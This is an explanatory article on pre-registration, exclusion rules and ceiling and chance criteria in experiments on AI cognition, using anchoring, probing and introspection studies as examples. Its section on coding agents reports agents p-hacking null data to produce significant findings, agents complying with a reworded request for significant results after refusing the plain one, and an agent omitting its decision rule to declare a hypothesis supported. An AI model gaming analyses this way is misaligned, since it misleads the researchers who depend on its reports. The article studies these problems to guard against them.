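# Pre-registration, exclusion rules, and ceiling and chance criteria in experiments on AI cognition

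## How experiments on AI cognition work and how they can mislead

Experiments on AI cognition study what an AI model knows, how it represents what it knows, and how well it can report on its own workings. Most of them concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers borrow the designs from psychology and neuroscience because, as Yax and Palminteri (2026) explain in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour remain largely opaque, and psychologists have long studied minds without direct access to the brain.

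Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that running one more version of an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies. Each version involves choices that no principle settles, such as which model to use, how to word the question and how to score the answer. A researcher who tries enough versions will often find the result they hoped for, and may not notice that they found it by trying so many.

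Three safeguards help keep experiments on AI cognition from misleading researchers. A pre-registration is a time-stamped record of the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan that researchers make before they see the data. An exclusion rule states which data they may leave out. A ceiling or chance criterion states when a model's score is too high or too low for the experiment to test its hypothesis.

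### A behavioural experiment

Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, separate research on a model's behaviour, meaning the relation between what goes in and what comes out, from research on its inner workings. Anchoring is a good example of the behavioural kind. In people, an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards itself. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, looked for the same thing in models. They asked for the weight of a pelican in kilograms, with or without the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 114" in front. They had 40 questions like this and put each one to a model 100 times with the stray number and 100 times without. (Repetition matters because a model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can draw different answers.)

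Each run is a trial. The two versions of the question are conditions, and the version without the number is the baseline for comparison. Huang and colleagues computed a p-value for each question to decide whether the answers differed. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the number had no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the effect is unreal. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. When there is no effect, a sound test still gives a significant result 5% of the time, and such a result is called a false positive.

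Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored when p was below 0.05 and the answers changed by more than 20% on average. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, was anchored on 67.5% of the questions, GPT-4o on 12.8%, and the reasoning model Qwen3 on 5.0%. Qwen3's figure amounts to two of 40 questions, about as many as would pass the p-value threshold by chance if the slot machine had no effect. The 20% requirement should lower that chance count somewhat, but it ignores the direction of the change, so random variation alone will make the average change larger than zero. The evidence that stray numbers anchor answers is therefore strong for Llama-3.2-1B but thin for Qwen3.

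The baseline also has a weakness, because the two conditions differ by a whole sentence and not just a number. Perhaps any odd sentence about a slot machine changes the answer. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the sentence in both conditions and replacing the number in the baseline with a string of X's of the same length. On multiple-choice questions, the answers of all four models they tested still shifted towards the anchor. In the most affected model, low anchors moved the expected answer down by 14% of the range of options and high anchors moved it up by 20%. In the two Llama models, the shifts were only 2% to 6%.

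### An internal experiment

As a language model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers train a small model, called a probe, to read one piece of information from these activations. The approach comes from brain imaging. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that neuroscientists train classifiers on scans to decode what a brain represents at a given moment. This is easier with a language model because researchers can read every artificial neuron exactly.

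Probes are useful when a model might hold information that it does not state, as in current research on introspection. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, injected "thoughts" into models' activations and found that the models could at least sometimes detect and describe them, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026). In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) used a narrower task. As a model reads nine numbered sentences, the researchers add a fixed vector to its activations for one of them, without changing the words, and then ask the model which sentence it was. On the same trials, they use a probe to try to identify the sentence from the activations just before the model replies.

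The experiment used OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers publish its weights from every stage of training. The probe could locate the change long before the model could report it. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, the probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answer was right 11.1% of the time. In the finished base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%.

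The 11.1% is one in nine, the chance level, which is the score to expect from a system that lacks the ability. It is less informative than it looks because the researchers altered each of the nine positions equally often. A model that always answered "sentence 1" would score exactly 11.1%, and a model that could not yet make sense of any question would also score 11.1% on average.

It is also unsafe to rely only on a chance level calculated by division. In a further experiment, Rubin and colleagues trained probes on the finished model's activations from well after the list had ended, instead of asking the model a question. The probe scored 14.8% with an injection four times the typical size of an activation, compared with a calculated chance level of 11.1%. But it also scored 14.1% with no injection, when there was nothing to find. Without that baseline, the 14.8% would have looked like a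 small discovery. Rubin and colleagues could not establish why the probe scored above 11.1% without an injection, and they drew no conclusion from the comparison.

An experiment with only one baseline can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on which baseline is used. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used models' activations to predict whether an answer was correct, with 12 models and three tests of knowledge, or 36 combinations in all. These predictions beat cloze scoring, one way of scoring the model's own output, in 34 of the 36 combinations. They lost in all 36 to the best score from the model's choice among lettered options.

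The ceiling, at the other end of the scale, is a score so near the maximum that an improvement cannot show. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much a model's activations add to other signals in detecting the model's mistakes. The measure, AUROC, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. On multiple-choice questions, the activations added 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for another. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, they added 0.002 and 0.004. For one of the models, the identity of the identifier alone reached 0.983 on this task, so activations could add at most 0.017. The small gains therefore don't show that activations hold little information about the task.

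### Why choosing after the results breaks a test

The 5% rate of false positives holds for one test, chosen in advance. Suppose instead that a researcher tries several configurations, a configuration being one complete set of choices about the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the rules for reading and scoring answers. Vaccaro's own demonstration with anchoring covered 2,430 of them. If there is no real effect, each test stays above 0.05 with probability 0.95. If the tests are also independent, all *k* of them stay above it with probability 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

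1 − 0.95^k

If there is no real effect and each configuration is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 23% for 5 configurations, 40% for 10, and 64% for 20. A researcher who runs 20 and reports the best one is more likely than not to report an effect that doesn't exist. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated ten uncorrelated outcome measures and found a rate close to the calculated 40%. Larger samples did not lower it, so researchers studying models can't fix the problem by running more trials, which are the easiest thing for them to add.

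Configurations of one experiment are seldom independent. They tend to share questions, and a model that gets one wording of a question wrong will usually get another wording wrong too. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* gives the general formula for the chance of at least one false positive as 1 − P(Z₁ ≤ c, …, Z_k ≤ c), where each Z is the result of one test and c is the cut-off for significance. If 20 configurations always gave identical results, they would amount to one test and the chance would be 5%. If their results correlate at 0.5, the chance is about 34% for one-sided tests.

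Correlation between tests makes an experiment less likely to produce any false positives, but it does not change their average rate, which is still one in 20 tests. Most experiments have none, and a few have several at once. A researcher who sees the same effect under four wordings may therefore mistake what is mostly one accident for four separate confirmations.

P-hacking, as Stefan and Schönbrodt define it, is anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one, such as trying another outcome measure or another rule for outliers. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is presenting a hypothesis drawn from the data as though it had come first. *Measuring transparency in the social sciences* calls HARKing circular, because the researcher "tests" the hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. Bell and Kampman (2021) write in *Perspectives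 on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that HARKing in machine learning can mean trying various ideas on a standard benchmark and writing up the most promising.

Both terms sound like accusations, and Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, think that this has done harm. Researchers who know that they ran only one analysis conclude, perhaps wrongly, that they don't have the problem. For example, someone who runs the pelican experiment might find that high numbers shift the estimates while low ones do not. They reason that a pelican cannot weigh much less than a few kilograms, so low anchors can't lower the estimates much, and they test only the high anchors. But if only the low anchors had worked, they could have reasoned that a 114-kilogram pelican is too implausible to influence anyone, and tested only the low ones. They honestly ran one test,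 but its false-positive rate is still above 5%, because a different result would have led them to choose a different and equally defensible test.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference does not require pre-registration, and in principle that seems right. Someone who runs 20 tests can require p below 0.0025 for each (0.05 divided by 20), report all of them, and keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5% or less without registering anything. But this correction requires knowing how many tests to count. The pelican researcher would have to include tests that they never ran and perhaps never thought of, and nobody can count those afterwards.

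An analysis is confirmatory if the researchers fixed its hypothesis and decision rule before seeing the data. It is exploratory if they chose or changed either one afterwards, in which case it can suggest a hypothesis but not test it. Exploratory work is just as valuable, and most discoveries presumably start with it, but it becomes a problem when readers cannot tell it from confirmatory work.

Rubin and colleagues state that they chose the setting for their main comparison after examining a wider range of layers and strengths. The gap between 98.3% and 11.1% is far too wide to be luck, so a false positive is unlikely, but the choice affects how typical the result is. They used the injection layer and strength at which the finished model answered best, where it scored 89.6%. With the injection six layers later, at the same strength, it scored 37.7%. Readers would form quite different impressions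 of what the model can do depending on which score a paper reported. In experiments on language models, effects that anyone can reproduce in the chosen configuration but that fade in a nearby one may be a more common problem than false positives.

### Where pre-registration came from

Medicine adopted pre-registration before psychology did. Organisers of clinical trials have long had to register them, and the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted the practice later and under pressure. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-positive psychology*, used simulations and two experiments to show how easily flexible choices produce significant results when there is no real effect. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, published replications of a set of psychology studies.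 Significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, and the replications' effects were about half as large, in Vaccaro's summary.

The other originals were not necessarily all false positives. A replication can miss a real effect, and journals that prefer significant results will publish inflated ones even when every researcher behaves well. But when 97% of the studies in a literature succeed and most of the successes do not replicate, the results have clearly been selected at some stage. Pre-registration spread quickly in psychology after that. Bell and Kampman recommended it for machine learning in 2021, when several workshops at major conferences were already accepting only pre-registered work. Vaccaro has now written a template for experiments on AI agents.

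Pre-registration, exclusion rules, and ceiling and chance criteria are each meant to prevent a different error. Consider an experiment that tests whether a number from a slot machine shifts a model's estimate of a pelican's weight. Pre-registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing their hypothesis and analysis after seeing the results. A researcher who registered an analysis of high and low anchors together, with specific wording and models, can still analyse the high anchors alone, but has to call that exploration. Exclusion rules, fixed beforehand, cover unusable answers. Models refuse, ramble or answer in the wrong unit, and a researcher who decides case by case which of those answers to drop can move the average without changing the analysis plan. Ceiling and chance criteria guard against drawing a conclusion from a measurement that could not have come out otherwise. If a model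 has memorised the pelican's weight and gives the same figure every time, the slot machine's number will not change its answer, and a researcher would conclude that the model resists anchoring even if the experiment was pre-registered and excluded no data.

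## Choices that can change the result of an experiment on a model

A researcher has thousands of ways to test whether an irrelevant number shifts a model's estimate of a pelican's weight. Vaccaro lists 31 choices that can affect such an experiment, in seven groups that range from selecting the model to reporting the result.

### From the model to the write-up

Someone who asks six models the pelican question can leave out the three that didn't give the hoped-for answer. The version of a model can also change the result. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) tested models' basic commitments with a series of challenges in October 2025, and again in February 2026 with newer models. Some of the newer models kept their commitments under early challenges that had made their predecessors abandon them, but gave them up under later challenges. An experiment that used only the early challenges could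 have found either stability or collapse, depending on the month. Researchers also choose between a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version that its developer has trained further, for example to follow instructions.

Researchers have the most freedom in writing the prompt. They choose its wording, the order of its parts, how much background to include and whether to show the model a few worked examples. They can put an instruction in the user's message or in the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions. Psychologists usually fix their questions before they collect data, but people who experiment on models often refine a prompt in response to the answers. If "The slot machine stopped on 114" has no effect, a researcher may reasonably think that the sentence is too obviously irrelevant and write a better one, but testing the new sentence also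 gives them a second chance to find the effect they predicted.

Sampling settings control how randomly a model picks its words. The best known is temperature. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at a higher temperature it picks less likely words more often. A token budget limits how much the model may write, including any reasoning before the answer, so a model might anchor when it has to answer immediately but not when it can reason first. Vaccaro warns in particular against giving one condition a larger token budget than another. Experiments on agents, models that use tools and act over many steps, add choices about memory, tools and the number of agents.

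When a reply is empty or garbled, researchers often send the request again. This is harmless if they retry every failed reply in the same way, but it can bias the result if they mainly retry those that would count against the hypothesis. Refusals raise a similar problem, since researchers can drop them, retry them or count them as a kind of answer.

A parser, the program that extracts the answer from the model's reply, can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose that on a four-option test the parser finds no letter in 40% of the replies and records each of these as "A". If "A" is the right answer a quarter of the time, the model's accuracy comes out ten points higher than if those replies had counted as wrong. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) examined this fault in three small models. The distortion was large in two of them and appeared again in a replication.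 The third was unaffected because the parser found an answer in every reply. Replication guards against chance results but not against this fault, because a faulty parser makes the same mistake every time.

To turn the answers into a result, the researcher can then compare mean estimates, compare medians, or count the questions on which the estimates moved. If one reply in 100 puts the pelican at 5,000 kilograms, the mean rises by about 50 kilograms and the median hardly changes. The researcher could reasonably drop that reply as an outlier or keep it and use the median, but if they decide after seeing both results, they can pick the one they prefer. The same problem arises with the choice of statistical test.

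Very little of this appears in the published paper. Vaccaro gives the examples of a paper that reports results from GPT-4 but omits that its authors also tested Claude and Gemini, and one that presents a prompt but omits the dozens of drafts before it.

### Many choices at a few cents each

Vaccaro argues that the low cost of each run is a danger because experiments on a model's behaviour are also so flexible. Psychologists have about as many choices, but they must recruit and pay more people for each new version of an experiment. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are about as cheap to run, but their questions and scoring are fixed, so researchers have less to adjust.

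Twelve wordings, five models, four temperatures, three ways of handling refusals and three outcome measures can be combined into 2,160 configurations. Running all of them at five cents each would cost $108.

The low cost could also help readers, since anyone who doubts a result can rerun the experiment. Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces only the configuration the researchers settled on, and that reviewers working to a deadline are unlikely to test others. That seems right about reviewers, but the researchers themselves can run every configuration and publish all the results, which is rarely practical with human participants.

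### Running every configuration

A specification curve shows how many defensible versions of an analysis support a conclusion, and which choices change the result. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who set out the method in 2020, advise researchers to list every such version, run them all and plot the results in order of size. To check whether chance could have produced the whole curve, researchers remove the effect from the data, for example by shuffling the condition labels, and run all the analyses again.

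Vaccaro produced such a curve for anchoring. She crossed

- nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama)
- three system prompts (one that gave the model a human-like persona, one that offered an incentive, and none)
- three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer
- three ways of delivering the anchor (as a comparison, embedded in the text, or incidental)
- five estimation questions
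- two rules for outliers (keep or drop)

which makes 2,430 configurations. For each one she computed an anchoring index. In the version that Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced for people in 1995, the index is the gap between the answers after a high and a low anchor, divided by the gap between the anchors themselves. Zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

The results ranged from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0, far beyond the human range. A researcher could have picked configurations to show that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. They could even have reported consistent anchoring "across three models from different families", which sounds like a robustness check, by selecting the configurations that showed it.

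Some of the curve's width, however, reflects real differences between models and between questions, so the width doesn't measure how much researchers can bend a result. Huang and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3 differ in how easily a number sways them, and a model that knows the answer to one question may have to guess at another. A paper that reports anchoring in a Llama model and another that reports none in a Gemini model may therefore both be right. Most researchers would also average over the five questions instead of reporting one, which would narrow the range. Random variation adds to the spread, but readers can't tell how much because Vaccaro doesn't give the number of runs behind each index. She presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether models anchor.

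It helps to work out how much of the variation in results comes from each choice. Crainic, Yee and Koh did this in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* for language models that stand in for survey respondents. They checked whether simulated answers to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, showed the expected gap between the parties. They varied the model, persona, question framing, system message style, temperature and number of examples. Their grid of choices had 2,592 combinations, and they ran 600 specifications across six models.

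On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variance in the answers and the model for 6.5%. On the other two questions, the model mattered most. The partisan gap appeared on all three questions and went in the same direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of specifications. The general conclusion is therefore hard to overturn, although about one in six specifications failed to support it on one question. But specifications can agree on an inaccurate result. On the well-posed questions, the simulated gaps were 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the gaps among real voters.

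### When a model does the scoring

Researchers often use a second model to score answers that a parser can't handle, such as explanations or moral judgements, so they also have to choose that model's prompt, version and settings. The best evidence on how much these choices can matter comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label large collections of text.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies and had 18 models redo them with a range of prompts, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion drawn from a model's labels as wrong if it differed from the one drawn from the reference labels.

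The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the strongest models and about 50% with the smallest. The models missed real effects more often than they produced false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some configurations that classified ideology. Deliberate manipulation was even easier, since at least one configuration gave a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect in the reference labels. Where there was an effect, at least one configuration hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%.

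The wording of the prompt explained less than 1% of the variance in this risk, even though a few paraphrases are enough to manufacture a finding. The likely reason is that no wording is reliably better than another, but each produces slightly different labels, which can push a borderline result across the significance threshold. Error rates approached 70% when p was close to 0.05.

Borderline cases probably make the figures look somewhat worse than they should. Baumann and colleagues treated a hypothesis as having no true effect if the reference labels gave a p-value above 0.05. A p-value of 0.06 is not evidence that an effect is absent, and a new sample of texts with human labels could easily have given 0.04. Some of the models' "wrong" conclusions are therefore disagreements between two uncertain measurements. Borderline cases can't explain the reversals, where the model's labels gave a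 significant effect in the opposite direction.

### How many answers count

Researchers can also miscount their data. They can easily give a model the same prompt 150 times, then run a statistical test that counts each answer as a separate piece of evidence. These answers are usually much alike, so they contain less information than answers to 150 different prompts.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt resemble each other no more than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are identical. With *m* answers per prompt, the design effect is

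1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

and dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size. With 150 answers and an ICC of 0.69, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.69, or about 104, so the 150 answers are worth about 1.4 independent ones. More repetition barely helps. However large *m* becomes, the effective sample size per prompt can't exceed 1 divided by the ICC, which here is 1.45.

The figure of 0.69 comes from *Establishing best practices in large language model research* (Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed an experiment on bias in peer review. In the original experiment, von Wedel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject 30 medical abstracts, pairing each abstract with each of 30 universities from three tiers of prestige. They ran each of the 900 pairings 250 times, for 225,000 decisions. The model accepted 38.4% of abstracts from top-tier universities,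 37.5% from the middle tier and 36.7% from the lowest. In a test that treated every decision as independent, the odds of acceptance were 1.04 times as high for the top tier as for the middle one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.06 and p below 0.001.

With 250 answers per pairing, the design effect is about 173, which makes the 225,000 decisions equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones. Gallo and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for the correlation within abstracts and universities. The odds ratio was now 1.07, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.22 and a p-value of 0.27. The difference between the lowest and middle tiers was also no longer significant. Thirty abstracts and 30 universities were too few to tell whether GPT-3.5 was biased. Because the interval reaches 1.22, the bias could be larger than first reported.

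The formula probably overstates the loss in this experiment. A design effect of 173 should make a confidence interval about 13 times as wide (the square root of 173), but the interval for the top tier grew only six or seven times as wide. Differences in quality between abstracts presumably cause much of the correlation, but they largely cancel out when tiers are compared, because every abstract appeared with every university.

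Von Wedel and colleagues argued in reply to an earlier criticism that repeated answers might count as independent samples, given the model's complexity and randomness. Whether they do depends on the claim. Repeated answers are good evidence for a claim about only those 900 prompts, and GPT-3.5 probably did favour the top tier slightly on them. A claim about how the model treats prestigious universities in general requires more universities and more abstracts. Likewise, the 100 repetitions in Huang and colleagues' anchoring experiment can establish that a number shifts the estimate of a pelican's weight, but a claim about anchoring in general rests on 40 questions, not thousands of answers. Rewording the prompt does not necessarily make answers independent. In a second dataset, where Gallo and colleagues compared five prompting strategies for medical diagnosis, the ICC was 0.73.

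### When an AI agent does the analysis

Researchers increasingly give their analysis to coding agents, language models that write and run programs. In a survey from early 2026, 20% of quantitative social scientists said they used them regularly. Most of the evidence on how these agents handle flexible choices in an analysis comes from social science and economics, but experiments on models involve much the same choices.

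Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, the lowest rate of the four. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate was 98%. A researcher who ran about 15 independent tests and reported the best one would match the lowest rate, and one who ran about 76 would match the highest. Asking for a compelling finding encourages a search, so these rates probably don't apply to an agent with a precise plan to follow.

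Unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct its p-values. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Call the reported p-value *u*. Let *a*₁ be the share of reruns in which the agent chooses that analysis when it gives a p-value of *u* or less on the subsample, and *a*₀ the share when it gives a higher one. Then

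corrected p = *u a*₁ / (*u a*₁ + (1 − *u*) *a*₀)

The p-value doesn't change if the agent chooses the analysis equally often in favourable and unfavourable subsamples. But if the agent reported p = 0.03 and chooses the analysis in 80% of the favourable subsamples and 30% of the others, the corrected p-value is 0.076, which is no longer significant. In a reanalysis of survey data on immigration, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. The agents' own corrections for multiple testing did not solve the problem, because the agents had looked at the data before deciding which tests to correct for.

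The method needs an agent that chooses the same analysis fairly often, which is less likely when the request is open-ended. It also assumes that the person wrote the instructions without looking at the data. If someone reads the result and then rewords the request, rerunning the agent cannot reveal that selection. The wording can matter a good deal. Asher and colleagues (2026) found that agents refused a plain request for significant results but complied with a reworded one, according to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software tool for studying p-hacking.

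Agents can also disagree when nobody asks for a particular result. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 agents test the same six hypotheses on the same stock-market data, and the results varied considerably, partly because the agents chose different measures. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, added a short statement of belief to the agents' instructions, such as one for or against immigration, and told every agent to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. Part of the gap between agents remained after the researchers shuffled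 the data so that there was no relationship to find.

The two groups of agents started with nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and the final analyses they chose suited their stated beliefs even better. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Reviewers would have had trouble spotting the problem, since 86% of the analyses passed an AI review for major errors, and most of the human experts who checked a sample of 40 passed 78% of them.

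Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result on the same immigration question. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each and found that an anti-immigration belief in the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates or conclusions. Miao and colleagues compared the single result each agent selected, while Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates an agent produced, which may explain part of the conflict. It can't explain all of it, because Miao and colleagues' agents had already diverged before they selected a result.

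With an explicit instruction to look for support, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, while its estimates stayed essentially the same. It left out its rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four out of six to be negative and significant, rather than loosening it.

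## What a pre-registration fixes and how it is locked

In a pre-registration, researchers write down the rule for drawing a conclusion from their estimates before the data exist, along with the other choices that could change the result. This guards against leaving the rule out, which a person can do as easily as a coding agent can. Vaccaro's template for experiments on models sorts these choices into fields.

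### From a vague hypothesis to a registrable one

The hypothesis "irrelevant numbers influence language models" is too vague to register. If one model in six shifted its answers on three questions out of 40, in either direction, a researcher could claim support. A registrable version spells out what "influence" leaves open: on 40 listed questions, one named model gives higher estimates after a high number than after a low one, by at least a tenth of the gap between the two numbers on average. A researcher could fill in the main fields like this:

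| Field | Entry | Choice it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One exact version and the dates of access | Switching models after the first results |
| Prompts | Full text of all 40 questions, each with its low and high number | Rewording until the effect appears |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1, at most 200 tokens, 50 replies per question and condition | Running more replies when the result is close, or giving one condition more room to reason |
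| Scoring | A parser (code attached), and a named judge model with a fixed prompt for replies the parser can't read | Reading unclear replies in the hypothesis's favour |
| Exclusions | One retry for a reply without a number, then drop it | Dropping inconvenient replies |
| Primary outcome | Anchoring index from the median estimates, averaged over questions | Picking whichever measure moved |
| Test | One-sided t-test on the 40 indices, at the 5% level | Picking the test with the smallest p-value |
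| Decision rule | Supported if p < 0.05 and the mean index is at least 0.1; contradicted if the whole 90% confidence interval is below 0.1; otherwise inconclusive | Deciding afterwards what counts as support |
| Pilot history | Six wordings tried on ten other questions; two showed an effect | Hiding the search that led to the prompt |
| Variants | The same test on two more named models, with all results reported | Reporting only the versions that worked |

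The test counts the 40 questions, not the 4,000 replies, as separate pieces of evidence.

A pre-registration would need to specify the exact model version, because a company can change the model behind a name. Vaccaro's example is to write "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". For models that anyone can download, she asks for a fingerprint of the exact weights and a note of any compression. She also encourages researchers to archive every input and output of a proprietary model, because its behaviour may change even under a fixed version number. The pre-registration also has to quote the prompts word for word, including any worked examples, along with the rules for selecting documents that the model retrieves.

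The judge model also needs to be fixed in advance. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether open models obey an instruction to answer only when their chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. Moon used one language model as the main grader and checked it against a simple program that looked for matching answers and set phrases. Two of the seven main hypotheses would have come out differently under the program, so a researcher free to choose the grader after seeing the results could have chosen the outcome for those two.

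A decision rule based only on the p-value can also mislead, because with enough data even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. Moon's models scored 0.037, with p below 0.001, on a scale where 0 means that a model ignores the threshold and 1 means that it follows it exactly. Moon had decided beforehand that a 95% upper bound below 0.10 would count as a clear negative result. The models did respond to the threshold, but far too weakly to count as following it.

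Under Vaccaro's rule, researchers list every variant before the run and report all of them. Researchers can also register if-then rules, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot's accuracy is too high. Finally, they confirm in writing that data collection has not begun.

### What each kind of lock proves

A plan is worth little if its author can rewrite it after seeing the data. Readers need to know what the plan said, when it existed, and whether the researcher had seen any results by then. Most ways of locking a plan establish only some of these facts.

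With a public registry, such as OSF Registries (run by the Center for Open Science) or AsPredicted, an outside organisation stores the plan and its date. This establishes what the plan said and when it was registered, but not what the researcher already knew. Someone who studies models could have run the whole experiment the evening before registering the plan.

Researchers can at least disclose what they have seen. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested when models gain from writing out their reasoning before they answer. Kurtulush registered the study publicly on 9 May 2026, after one of the three models had already run on two of the five benchmarks. The registration disclosed this in a foreknowledge statement, so readers can set aside those two of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, written reasoning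 raised accuracy by 68 percentage points for the model that had run before registration, and by 60 and 54 points for the other two. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the data Kurtulush had already seen. Readers still have to trust Kurtulush that the hypotheses came before any data.

Even a registry's date can need explaining. *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026), which concerns models that predict the effects of actions, lists five OSF registrations. According to the activity log, one was approved after the researchers had accessed the data it covered. They disclose this and provide a chronological record of when they first opened the outcome data used in their registered analyses.

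An embargoed registration is dated and stored in the registry but stays private for a time. The embargo protects an unpublished idea and keeps the test questions off the public web, where they could end up in the training data of later models. Once the plan is public, it proves as much as an ordinary registration. Until then, outsiders cannot check it, and a researcher could file several conflicting plans and cite the one that matched the results. This is easier to expose if the registry eventually publishes every plan.

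Many researchers lock the plan themselves with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, changing one comma produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make a different file with the same fingerprint. A hash can therefore prove that a plan has not changed since someone recorded the hash. But the hash doesn't include a date, and a researcher who keeps the record in their own repository can also change the file's timestamps.

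Several papers from 2026 acknowledge that their registration files don't prove when the predictions were written. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) lists hashes and file times for 16 registration documents "as a record, not as proof", since depositing them now cannot show when anyone wrote them. Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, describes similar files as "local records, not a third-party registry". In one of these files, Fukushima predicted that groups of 32 AI agents debating a claim would stop settling on a wrong answer once each agent read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. Fukushima tested this in 1,414 debates, and the prediction failed. When few agents started out correct, the group still reached the wrong answer at least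 75% of the time, far above Fukushima's 20% criterion. Unlike a successful prediction, this failure is some evidence that the record is honest, because someone forging the file afterwards would have written a prediction that fit the results better.

Moon calls the record of the threshold experiment "self-attested". Moon hashed each change to the plan into a chain, so that nobody could alter an early entry without redoing all the later ones. The chain's owner can still redo them, so readers have to trust the order of the early steps. One outside timestamp, obtained after the models had produced all their replies but before anyone had graded them, proves that the plan existed before grading. It gives less protection to two of the hypotheses, which used numbers read directly from the models' answer probabilities. Those numbers needed no grading and already existed when Moon obtained the timestamp.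 Moon also discloses keeping the hash of the original frozen plan but not an exact copy of the file. The hash can't verify anything without the file, so readers depend on the log of changes.

Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, tied the plan to the data more closely. The experiment put a model in a text adventure where it had to declare whether it had completed its quest, while a game engine tracked whether it had. Each run's log recorded the exact version of the repository used, which also contained the decision rules. In one series, Bronder committed the rules 18 seconds before the run began. In the first series, Bronder drafted them during the run, but before reading any results. Bronder argues that faking the order would require fabricating hours of logs and millions of tokens of text. That makes it hard to attach new rules to an old run. But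 a dishonest researcher could run the experiment, look at the results, write suitable rules and run it again, and every log from the second run would be genuine. Bronder acknowledges that the author controls the commit times and plans to use an outside registry for the next series.

A sealed test set locks the data instead of the plan. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) compares AI decision models with market prices. The researchers wrote their plan on 24 October 2026, before they had any model output. Four days later they computed one hash over the plan, the settings and the analysis code. A software lock on the 2026 prices checks this hash, and a log records every time anyone reads the data. The lock prevents researchers from quietly changing an analysis and trying again, but they could still look up the prices elsewhere because the prices are public. The researchers also built the lock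 themselves, and a seal is more convincing when an outsider holds the data.

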